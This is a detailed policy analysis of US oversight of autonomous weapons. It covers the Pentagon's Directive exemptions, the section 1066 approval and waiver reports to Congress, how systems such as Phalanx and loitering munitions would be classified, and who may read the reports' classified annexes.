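In the Government Accountability Office survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. A team that looks for risks is likely to find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. But the register would not show which risks the approvers knew about, or whether anyone had reduced them.

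The register's most serious gap is probably that it leaves out incidents, which are the best evidence of whether the approvers made the right decision. If weapon D attacked a friendly vehicle a month after troops received it, the register would still list it as "approved".

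## Which weapons would be missing from the register?

Many autonomous weapons would never appear in the approval register, even if every report were complete and on time. The lists in the section 1066 report follow the Directive's review process, so a weapon that needs no senior review normally does not appear in them. It does not appear in the waiver notifications either, because a weapon exempt from review does not need a waiver.

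The Directive does not apply to some systems, and it exempts others from senior review. A weapon can also be too early in development for a review, or similar enough to an approved weapon to share its approval.

| System | Wording in the Directive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of crewed ships, aircraft, vehicles and bases | Operator-supervised, against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | Exempt |
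| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Operator-supervised, "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system" | Exempt |
| Jammers and similar devices | "non-lethal, non-kinetic, force against materiel targets" | Exempt, and not lethal anyway |
| Cyber tools | "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" | Outside the Directive |
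| Mines | "Mines" | Outside the Directive |
| Unarmed drones and vehicles | "Unarmed platforms" | Outside the Directive |
| AI that recommends targets | "systems that are not weapon systems" | Outside the Directive |
| Research and early prototypes | Approval comes "before formal development" | No review due yet |
| Variants of approved weapons | "not substantially different from what was previously approved" | The earlier approval covers them |

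An exempt autonomous weapon might still appear in the register as "under review" during legal review, but a semi-autonomous weapon would not, because section 1066 covers only autonomous weapons.

The Directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones. If the agency operated an autonomous weapon by itself, the weapon would not appear on any list required by section 1066.

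### Weapons that defend ships, bases and drones

The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases is fairly narrow. It covers only operator-supervised weapons that fire at materiel (equipment, not people). The attack must also be very fast or very large, as when a missile will arrive in seconds and a sailor cannot approve each shot.

The 2023 version of the Directive widened this exemption to include "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and no supervisor was on site, and noted that Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003. That may slightly overstate the exemption, which covers only weapons that a person can stop. But the definition depends on whether engineers designed the weapon to allow intervention, so a weapon that occasionally loses its link would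 probably stay exempt.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the department added in 2023, is much looser. It does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, or require the defence to be local. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without a senior review having been held, as long as it did not target people. The Directive does not explain how the limit to materiel applies to tanks, which have people inside.

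A supervisor would still have to be able to stop the cannon, but a service could place a fairly aggressive weapon in this category without reading the wording very loosely.

### Mines, unarmed drones and early prototypes

A mine is arguably the oldest weapon that attacks without further human input. The Directive excludes mines but does not define them. A seabed device that recognised submarines by their sound and launched torpedoes at them would behave much like an autonomous weapon, but a navy could plausibly call it a mine.

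The Directive does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone until somebody arms it. Human Rights Watch noted criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service without weapons. On paper, the 2023 version largely closes this gap by requiring senior review of any autonomous weapon that has never had it, whatever the system was originally, unless an exemption applies.

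Because early research needs no approval, engineers can test a weapon for years before it appears in the register as "under review". Some weapons may skip the first review. The Department of Defense text requires both reviews for a weapon that the department plans to develop and then field. If a company designs a drone with its own money and the military buys it finished, the only review may be the one before fielding.

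Software updates to an approved weapon can also stay off the lists. CSIS suggested in 2022 that senior officials approve the procedure for retraining a weapon's AI and specify which new features would require another review. This is sensible because fully reviewing every update would be unworkable.

### Why the semi-autonomous label matters most

The semi-autonomous exemption is the only one open to lethal weapons meant for attack rather than defence, so whether an attack drone needs senior review depends on whether it is classed as semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Directive is not entirely clear about whether these weapons need review. Its main text requires senior review for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", while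 the test in its flow chart is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Suppose a drone's software includes an autonomous mode and the service orders crews never to use it. Using the flow chart, a programme manager could answer "yes" and skip the review. Under the main text, the drone arguably has both modes and needs one. The stricter reading seems better, because turning on an existing mode may take only a change of orders.

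The Directive requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a particular field, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval. This rule should stop a crew from quietly turning on the autonomous mode in a war. But it depends on the military policing itself, and none of the three reporting laws requires the department to report breaches to the defence committees.

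The service that wants a weapon decides, at least initially, whether it needs approval. Under the Directive, the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so they have to judge which weapons those are. Horowitz called the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group "essentially a clearing house" for people who are unsure, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). But services do not have to consult it. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to clarify which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs review.

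A service has an incentive to choose the label that avoids extra work, and it may also misunderstand the categories. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle. CSIS replied that there was no such rule, and that the Directive expressly exempted this kind of weapon from senior review. Pelini erred on the side of caution, but a service could just as easily err in the other direction.

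The committees would have trouble noticing that a weapon was missing, because no report to Congress lists the weapons that services have classified as semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt. The Directive does call for a written record of each decision. A register covering the years up to March 2019 would apparently have contained no reviews, because a spokesperson said then that no weapon had needed one. Readers would have had no way to check the classifications behind that statement.

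### How real systems would fare

| System | Likely category | In the register? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun | Operator-supervised defence | No |
| Switchblade 600, a loitering munition | Semi-autonomous | Probably not |
| Altius 600 and 700, armed drones | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used | Probably not, but it depends on their modes |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed combat aircraft | Depends on who selects the targets | Unclear |
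| Drone swarms | Depends on how they find their targets | Unclear |
| Maven Smart System, a targeting aid | Not a weapon | No |

Phalanx, a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship, is the easiest case. Hicks cited it and the Navy's Aegis destroyers as examples of autonomy that the department has used "for decades", DefenseScoop reported. If the Navy put the gun on an uncrewed ship, the looser exemption would apply instead.

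A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Just Security reported that operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 until the final dive, although the drone could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing its data link. Those versions were semi-autonomous because a person had already selected the target.

The Altius drones are harder to classify. Their maker, Anduril, has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which means the drone can carry out the whole attack while a person supervises. An attack drone used this way would need senior review, because supervised weapons are exempt only when they defend something. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. To classify them, outsiders would need to know which modes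 the American versions have and whether the military intends to use them.

By contrast, Israel's Harpy would clearly belong in the register if the United States wanted to field it, because nobody selects the particular radar it attacks. According to CSIS, it can circle for up to nine hours, compare radar signals with a stored library and attack a source that matches.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft was still experimental in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, and so did not yet need a review. Entering formal development would not necessarily put it in the register. It is semi-autonomous if a pilot in another aircraft selects each target, even if it flies and aims itself, but it needs senior review if it can choose its own targets when the radio link fails. It is unclear from public information which description fits.

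Swarms are the hardest case. Hicks said that the drones in Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap ones, were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The War Department has since included AI-powered swarms in its AI Acceleration Strategy. The register would not list whole programmes, so whether a swarm appeared would depend on each type of drone in it and how that type finds its targets. Just Security gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. An operator selected the formation, but the drones have to search for individual tanks and work out which ones belonged to it. The Directive does not make clear whether this is still semi-autonomous. If a service decided that it was, it could keep the swarm off the lists.

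The register would not include the Maven Smart System because it is intelligence and targeting software, not itself a weapon. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg made it a formal programme in March 2026. Under the Directive's categories, a person who takes ten seconds to approve a target recommended by software is still the one selecting it. A Pentagon official quoted in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is right, Maven would not count as an autonomous weapon even under the broader definition CSIS proposed in 2026.

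The omission would become much more serious if the software began sending targets to drones without anyone's approval. A determined official could then argue that neither was an autonomous weapon, because the software is not a weapon and the drones do not select their targets. It would be sensible to treat the software and the drones as a single weapon system, but the Directive does not expressly require this.

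### Are the exemptions loopholes?

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that the Directive still had "significant loopholes". Its main example, however, was the waiver, and it accepted that the exemption for defending against incoming attacks might be legitimate. Its complaints about ambiguous terms and about who decides whether a weapon needs review are more relevant to the register.

Defenders of the exemptions argue that senior officials should concentrate on new risks. In 2022 CSIS pointed out that dozens of militaries already used cyber weapons and missile defences, and that these were broadly accepted, while a new kind of autonomous weapon would have to meet a high standard. Semi-autonomous and exempt autonomous weapons also still need a legal review and realistic testing under the Directive, however the Department of Defense buys them. When it reissued the Directive, the department said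 that it requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight for any weapon, and that senior review is in addition to these.

This is a good answer for Phalanx, which has been in service for decades. It is less convincing for uncrewed vehicles, because the exemption covering them did not exist when CSIS was writing and could include quite new weapons. It also does little to justify leaving exempt weapons out of the reports. Three senior officials may be right not to spend their time on a defensive gun, but the committees could reasonably want to know which weapons the services had decided to exempt.

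Many counter-drone weapons probably qualify for the defensive exemptions, and some of the ordinary checks on them are also becoming faster. In a September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the services to share completed legal reviews of these weapons. A service will also not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the announcement *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Reusing reviews saves time, but a mistake in the first one could affect every service that relied on it.

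### Project Agincourt and testing in combat

Faster buying could also change when a weapon reaches the register. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project brings troops, engineers and companies together in rapid development cycles. It will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to decide which to expand, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026).

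Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding under the Directive, but using a weapon in combat almost certainly does, even if it is a prototype. A new autonomous drone that hunts enemy vehicles in a war is in operational use, even if engineers are also collecting data on it. It would need approval for fielding, or a waiver, whether or not formal development had begun.

On this reading, Project Agincourt does not create a way around senior review. An official could still try to describe a combat trial as an "experiment", and how the department organises the work may make it harder to keep experiments and combat use distinct. The National Law Review lists one body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare.

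The review before formal development is easier to miss. If the military buys finished drones from companies, or moves from prototype to combat in a few months, formal development may have no obvious starting point. The committees might then not see a weapon in the register until it was ready for troops or already issued to them.

It is also unclear who would submit some of these weapons for review. Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to the combatant commands, but the Directive makes only one of them, Special Operations Command, responsible for submitting weapons. This may not matter much, because the National Law Review predicts that the services will still do most of the purchasing.

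A waiver might be tempting. Feinberg decides on waivers as Deputy Secretary, and Military Times reported that the office for uncrewed systems behind the project answers directly to him. Vincent writes that the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report to Hegseth. Either way, the people under pressure to move quickly are close in the chain of command to the official who can waive the review.

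There is no public evidence so far that Project Agincourt has put an autonomous weapon into use without a required review. West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department expands, but MeriTalk noted that the letter does not specify when operational testing will begin. None of these accounts mentions the Directive, so it is unclear how the project's leaders plan to fit senior review into their schedule.

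Guidance issued on 1 October calls for the Army to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (weapons such as artillery and missiles) by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review. If these weapons choose their own targets, some should appear in the section 1066 reports for 2027 and 2028. If the Army fields them on time and the lists stay empty, it has most likely classified them as semi-autonomous.

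## What is publicly known about approvals, waivers and reports so far?

Very little is publicly known. No official is known to have named a weapon that passed senior review, failed it or received a waiver. The first section 1066 report was due on 31 December 2025, but no copy is public, and there is no public sign that the defence committees received it. The fullest insider account, by Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains how senior review works but doesn't name a weapon that has been through it.

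| Date | Kind of evidence | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Official statement | No weapon has had to undergo senior review |
| December 2020 | Document | The Congressional Research Service writes that no weapon has gone through it |
| November 2022 | Document | The Service now writes that no weapon "is known to have gone through" it |
| January 2023 | Official statement | An official declines to comment on individual weapons |
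| May 2025 | Former official | Horowitz describes the review but names no weapon that has passed |
| March 2026 | Document | The Congressional Research Service writes that officials have not publicly confirmed whether the US has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons |
| June 2026 | Official statements | A human is always in the loop, and the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself |
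| June 2026 | Document | Bloomberg reveals targeting doctrine that anticipates "completely autonomous systems" |
| October 2026 | Document | Congress's watchdog publishes a survey of ten military AI projects |

### The early statements that there had been no reviews

The oldest and clearest official statement is from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review," according to a Breaking Defense article quoted by Human Rights Watch. This most naturally suggests that nobody had used the process in its first six years. But the statement could also have been true if the Deputy Secretary had granted several waivers, since a weapon with a waiver does not have to undergo the review, or if a service had wrongly decided that one of its weapons was exempt.

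In December 2020, the Congressional Research Service wrote more bluntly that no weapon had gone through senior review because the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory and was not developing any. That reason is insufficient, since the same document explains that some semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons also needed the review. The Service gives no source for the claim and may have been relying on what the department had said, so its statement adds little to the earlier one.

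One detail in the 2020 document does support them. Eight years after the Directive came out, the department was reportedly still writing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the review, which would be a little odd if it had already done several reviews.

The Service later became more cautious about claiming that no weapon had gone through the review. In the November 2022 version, which Human Rights Watch quoted, it wrote that the United States was "not currently known to be developing" these weapons and that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. The March 2026 version does not mention whether officials have reviewed a weapon. The Service may have dropped the claim because it learned something, but more likely it no longer had an official statement to rely on.

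### Official silence since 2023

On 30 January 2023, five days after the department reissued the Directive, a Pentagon official briefed civil society groups. When asked whether any weapon had been through senior review under the 2012 version, the official replied, "I'm not able to comment on individual weapons systems," according to Human Rights Watch. The official could have answered yes or no without discussing an individual weapon.

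The official also said that staff were "constantly having conversations about weapon systems to see how they fall under the directive". This suggests that the services were at least asking whether their weapons needed review, but it does not show that any of the weapons did.

Reporters have had no more success getting details. DefenseScoop wrote that officials "repeatedly declined" to share information about specific weapons. Its article *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the Directive.

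Officials were willing to say "none" in 2019, when that was a reassuring answer. They could easily have repeated it if it were still true, so the switch to "no comment" is weak evidence that the department has since reviewed a weapon. The evidence is weak because a department that expects to have something to hide later has a reason to stop answering early. Otherwise, its first "no comment" would reveal the change.

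In June 2026, officials did make two broader statements. One official told NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. Another told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, the second statement means the US military was not using any AI-driven autonomous weapon at the time. It would still be true if officials had approved such a weapon for development, or had cleared one for fielding that no unit was using yet.

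The first statement is harder to accept as worded. Horowitz writes that when a ship faces more incoming threats than a sailor can track, the operator switches the Navy's Phalanx gun to an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a person could. The Navy has deployed Phalanx since 1980 and has used it in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. A person decides to turn on the automatic mode but doesn't approve each shot.

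Horowitz thinks the phrase "in the loop" causes this sort of confusion because it can refer to either the person who authorises an operation or the person who controls a particular weapon. In the first sense, the official's statement is true but gives little information about autonomy, because someone also authorises the use of fully autonomous weapons.

The United States has used autonomous weapons, as the Directive defines them, for decades, and Phalanx is one example. This is often confused with the separate question of whether it has approved any that needed senior review, and the answer to that is not publicly known.

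### What Horowitz's account suggests

Horowitz ran the office that handles requests for review, so he should know the answer, or most of it, for the period up to the end of the Biden administration, but the 2025 article does not give it. The article's one detailed example of an autonomous weapon in service is Phalanx, which is exempt. Its other examples are hypothetical: a missile that finds its own target with computer vision, a later generation of the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft that attacks enemy bombers, and an autonomous tank.

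In the article, Horowitz was trying to persuade people inside the Pentagon that the Directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and he complained that fear of bureaucracy was holding the services back. An approved weapon would have been his best evidence, but he didn't mention one. This suggests that there were few or no approvals, or that any approvals were secret. His complaint supports the first explanation, since services that thought the Directive prohibited a weapon would probably not submit it for review.

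All of this concerns the period before 2025. The current administration has pushed much harder for autonomous weapons, and no one who has handled reviews under it has given a comparable account.

### Did the committees receive the first annual report?

The public record does not show whether the department delivered the first section 1066 report, what form it took, or whether it included a classified annex. The department could have delivered it on time without any public sign, because nobody has to publish the report or announce its arrival.

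Two Congressional Research Service papers narrow the possibilities slightly. The Service updated its primer on 26 March 2026, almost three months after the deadline, and still wrote that officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had or was developing these weapons. It probably would not have written this if the department had published a report naming an approved weapon. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated on 21 April, covers the department's disagreement with the AI company Anthropic, which did not want its models to power fully autonomous weapons. Like the primer, it describes the reporting duty without mentioning a report. The Service works for Congress and might have known about one, but its papers are public, so it could not have included anything the department had restricted.

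DefenseScoop would probably also have covered a public report. It covered section 1066 when the bill came out in 2024, but its June 2026 story on the Directive does not mention one.

This leaves four main possibilities:

- The committees have an unclassified report that names weapons, and nobody has released it.
- They have a short unclassified report, with the lists in a classified annex.
- They have a report with nothing on its lists.
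- The report is late, or the department never sent it.

The third is also possible. If the department had not approved, waived, refused or begun reviewing any lethal autonomous weapon in the period the Secretary chose to cover, a truthful report could list "none" in all four categories. That report would be quite important, because it would replace a spokesperson's remark from 2019 with a formal statement to Congress.

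A committee member or a spokesperson could confirm whether the first report was delivered without revealing anything about a weapon. Until someone does, there is no good basis for choosing among the four possibilities. The same problem will arise with the second report, due on 31 December 2026, unless someone announces its delivery.

### Waiver notifications

No waiver or waiver notification is known to have become public either. This is easier to explain than the lack of a public annual report, because the annual report is due whether or not anything has happened, whereas a notification is due only after the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. If there have been no waivers since the notification law took effect in December 2025, there should be no notifications.

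The war in Iran and the push to field new drones quickly have probably increased the pressure to use waivers since then. The exemptions may have kept the number of waivers down, but nobody outside the government can tell how much the pressure or the exemptions have mattered.

### Unclassified doctrine that the public could not read

An unclassified section 1066 report would not necessarily become public. The military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to fire at, is unclassified, but the department approved a new version in April 2026 without releasing or announcing it. The public learned of it in June because Bloomberg obtained access to the text, according to the story in NDTV.

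The department's September 2024 update to the doctrine was not public either. The department had posted earlier editions online, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for federal records, but in June 2026 the only edition available to the public was from 2018.

The doctrine's text gives a fuller picture than the official statements. The official who replied to Bloomberg stressed that humans remain in charge of every decision. That does not strictly conflict with the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting, since the official was describing the present and the chapter covers what may come. But someone who read only the statement would not have guessed that the military was planning for AI to take the lead.

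The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, so a short quotation about "completely autonomous systems" may understate its caution. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI's help but does not provide them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which one might have expected the department to want people to see.

After Bloomberg had seen the document, a Joint Staff spokesperson discussed it, calling the changes "significant" and the result of a process lasting several years. Officials may find it easier to discuss a document that a reporter has already read than to answer a general question about weapons reviews. They could similarly discuss a section 1066 report if part of it leaked, or if someone obtained the unclassified part through a records request.

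### The watchdog's survey of ten AI projects

The most detailed public evidence on how the Pentagon oversees military AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO, Congress's watchdog, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate report on the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2025 asked for the study. The final act for that year created the section 1066 report, which the department must submit, but nothing from it has appeared publicly so far.

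GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers were more than a year old when GAO published them.

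The sample is under 3% of the 378 AI projects the department had counted by February 2026, and officials said the real total was probably higher. GAO cautions that the results cannot be generalised to the rest of the department.

The survey found gaps in monitoring and in following the department's responsible-AI tenets. It also found that four of the ten teams had not identified any risks in operational use. This is arguably more worrying than the six teams that had identified risks, because a military AI project with no operational risks would be surprising.

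The organisations had done better on formal oversight. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. But these findings are mostly about paperwork, and an oversight body can exist without examining a particular project closely.

Two comments that Bot Mutiny picked out are directly relevant to weapons. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where engineers are likely to do some of the most sensitive weapons work. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. That could make it hard to meet the Directive's requirement that the department's own staff be able to audit the technology.

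The department's council for coordinating responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four organisations told GAO that they had problems during that time that working together could have eased. Most of the survey took place before the meetings resumed, so some answers might be better now. The council still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The department agreed to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage but, according to KJZZ, had done neither by 22 October.

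One organisational change could affect senior review. GAO reports that in August 2025 the department moved its chief AI officer, who had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve a weapon before formal development, and the AI officer has a representative on the working group that advises on these reviews. The move makes the AI officer somewhat less independent when advising the under secretary on AI risks, though this needn't cause trouble.

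The study is much less useful for learning which weapons officials have approved. The projects included automatic target recognition, which might be part of an autonomous weapon or only help a person choose a target. No press account of the study identifies a project that had been through senior review.

### Senators' letters

Individual members of Congress have also sought information. Gallego wrote to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump ordered the rewrite of the Directive, and asked him to answer six questions by 26 June. Gallego argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary could exploit this by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that threat and, if so, requested a copy of the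 assessment.

The letter contains no question about which weapons have passed senior review or received a waiver, and it does not mention the section 1066 report. One question is whether the department has briefed allies on autonomous weapons fielded in or passing through their territory. The question is not evidence that any have been fielded there. A full answer would reveal more about deployment than the annual report is required to, because the report's four lists do not include the weapons' locations.

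NOTUS reported that Gallego had not heard back before the deadline passed, so the story does not show that Hegseth ignored the letter. It is unclear whether the department answered later, because it could have replied privately and has no duty to publish what it tells a senator.

Three other Democrats, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, raised a broader concern in a letter of 21 September. They wrote that agencies had put the adoption of AI, and "experimentation" with it, ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Coons sits on the Appropriations Committee, so the first section 1066 report should have gone to their committees. Military Times did not report whether either had seen it.

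## Who can read the report and its classified annex?

Members of the defence committees should be able to read all of a section 1066 report, except perhaps the details of a few very tightly held programmes. Other members of the House can ask to see it. The public might not get even the unclassified part, because adding a classified annex probably exempts the whole report from the Pentagon's general duty to post its reports online.

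| Reader | Unclassified part | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the defence committees | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of those committees | Yes | Yes, perhaps without the most restricted programmes |
| Other representatives | On request | On request to the House Armed Services Committee |
| Other senators | Probably, on request | Depends on the committee |
| Committee staff | Yes | With a clearance and a need to know |
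| Members' personal staff | Yes | Two or three cleared aides per office at most, with a need to know |
| The public | Only if someone releases it | No |

### What can go in the annex

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules agencies follow when they classify information. It was still in force in late May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) cited it as the source of the three levels of secrecy (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret). There is no public sign that another order has since replaced it.

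An official can classify information only after concluding that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories. The most relevant here are "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. Others could apply in some cases, such as information from a foreign government that helped develop a weapon.

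Nearly everything in a section 1066 report concerns a weapon system, so the categories exclude very little and the damage test matters more. If the annex explained that the tank-hunting drone cannot recognise a tank under camouflage netting, an official could easily describe the harm from releasing that, but would find it harder to describe the harm from releasing only the date officials approved the drone.

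The order also bars officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment to a person or an agency. This ban is hard to enforce when the same fact is both embarrassing and sensitive. Suppose the approvers refused a drone because it kept mistaking buses for armoured vehicles. That would embarrass the service that built it, but an enemy could also use the information to fool the drone. An official could classify the refusal on the grounds that it would help an enemy, and nobody outside the department could easily show that the real motive was to avoid embarrassment.

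Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something are supposed to leave it unclassified. But under the order, this rule creates no rights that a court can review, so compliance depends on the officials themselves.

The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the test for secrecy and that no single fact reveals. The department could therefore classify a list of weapons whose names are all public, on the grounds that the list shows which kinds of autonomy the military has and lacks. This argument would not apply to an approval register that a private researcher compiled from published documents, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

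Classification is meant to be temporary. An official who cannot set an earlier date for declassification normally sets it ten years ahead, but can extend that to 25. A classified annex from December 2025 would normally be declassified at the end of 2035, or in 2050 at the latest unless an exemption applied.

### Does either law limit how much goes in the annex?

Under both reporting laws, the document sent to Congress "may include a classified annex", but 10 U.S.C. 130g, which covers waiver notifications, adds "as the Secretary determines necessary".

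The extra words could mean that the Secretary may use an annex only when one is necessary, or that the Secretary alone decides. The difference is small in practice, because a Secretary who wanted an annex would determine that it was necessary, and the law does not require an explanation.

Neither law limits how much of the report the department can move to the classified annex. A committee lawyer could argue that Congress ordered an unclassified report containing four lists, so at least some of each list must be unclassified. That is a reasonable account of what Congress wanted, but a weak legal argument, because the congressional text treats the annex as part of the report, so a list in the annex is still in the report.

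The executive order helps the committees slightly more than the two laws do, because it requires the department to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. If the department put a whole list in the annex to keep it together, a reader should be able to see which entries were classified. The committees could then ask the department to move the rest to the unclassified part.

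Someone with authorised access who thinks a classification is wrong can also challenge it. In his executive order on classification, Obama wrote that such people are "encouraged and expected" to do so, including those outside the agency that classified the information. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution, provide an impartial review and tell them about their right to appeal to an interagency panel. Cleared committee staff appear to qualify. It is less clear whether elected members do, because the order's usual conditions for access include a formal finding of eligibility and a signed nondisclosure agreement, which members do not normally need. The appeals panel consists of executive branch officials, including one from the Department of Defense, so it is not fully independent when it reviews the Pentagon's classification decisions.

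### Which members and staff can read it

On paper, House members have fairly broad access. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) require the chair's security procedures to ensure access to classified material for any member of the House who asks, whether or not they sit on the committee. Cleared staff with a need to know can also ask. A representative with no connection to defence could therefore ask to read the annex, although the rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether members must also show a need to know.

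The House intelligence committee has much stricter access rules. Its chair, after consulting the senior member of the other party, can let a House member who is not on the committee read all or part of a document, offer only a briefing, or refuse. The executive branch can also ask the committee to limit access. The annex does not have to go through this committee, so these restrictions should not normally apply to it.

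Before seeing classified information, every House member must take an oath not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath. The Senate also leaves more to its individual committees, so whether a senator outside the defence committees can read the annex depends on the committee that holds it.

Staff need security clearances to read the classified annex. According to the Congressional Research Service, representatives and senators can each have up to two personal staff with clearances. A senator can have a third if they sit on the Armed Services Committee, the defence appropriations subcommittee or one of a few other panels. Senators can also ask their party leaders for an exception. House personal staff cannot hold clearances for "sensitive compartmented information", a category that protects intelligence sources and methods, so they could not read any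 part of the annex that contained it.

Committees have their own cleared staff, who do not count towards these limits unless they also work for a member. These committee staff are probably the most likely to read the annex closely and compare it with the previous year's.

Rules about where classified material can be kept and discussed also make it harder to read. House offices may store Top Secret and special access material only in specially secured rooms. The Senate bans such material from senators' personal offices and bans discussion there of anything above Secret. A member may therefore have to make an appointment, go to a secure room and read without most of the staff who would normally help.

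If a committee aide built the approval register from several annexes, it would be classified too, because anyone who copies or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. The aide would have to keep the register under the same conditions as the annexes. The committee could use it, but could not post it online or send it to an outside expert who lacks a clearance.

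### The most secret programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme with extra limits on who can know about it. Under the executive order, the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can create one if they find that particular information faces an exceptional threat and that ordinary classification would not protect it. The Deputy Secretary also decides waivers under the Directive, so one official could both exempt a weapon from senior review and restrict who knows about it.

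Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the defence committees some protection against this. It prohibits the department from starting a special access programme until it has notified them and 30 days have passed. Under that section, the defence committees include the two appropriations subcommittees on defence.

Section 119 also allows the Secretary to leave information out of certain reports on these programmes if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give the omitted information, and the reason for omitting it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees and two subcommittees. That is at most 12 people, and fewer if the same person leads both a committee and its subcommittee.

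The power to leave out details applies only to reports under section 119. These used to include yearly reports on existing and new programmes, but according to a note in the Code, the duty to submit them ended on 31 December 2021. Section 119 still requires reports when the department plans to change a programme's classification or make secret information about it public.

Section 1066 has no similar provision for withholding entries. If officials approved a lethal autonomous weapon inside a special access programme, the department would still have to list it in the annual report, which the law entitles the full committees to receive. But the department might apply the section 119 approach anyway and show the entry only to the committees' leaders. Other members would then have no way to tell that the annex they read omitted a weapon, and the leaders might not be free to tell them.

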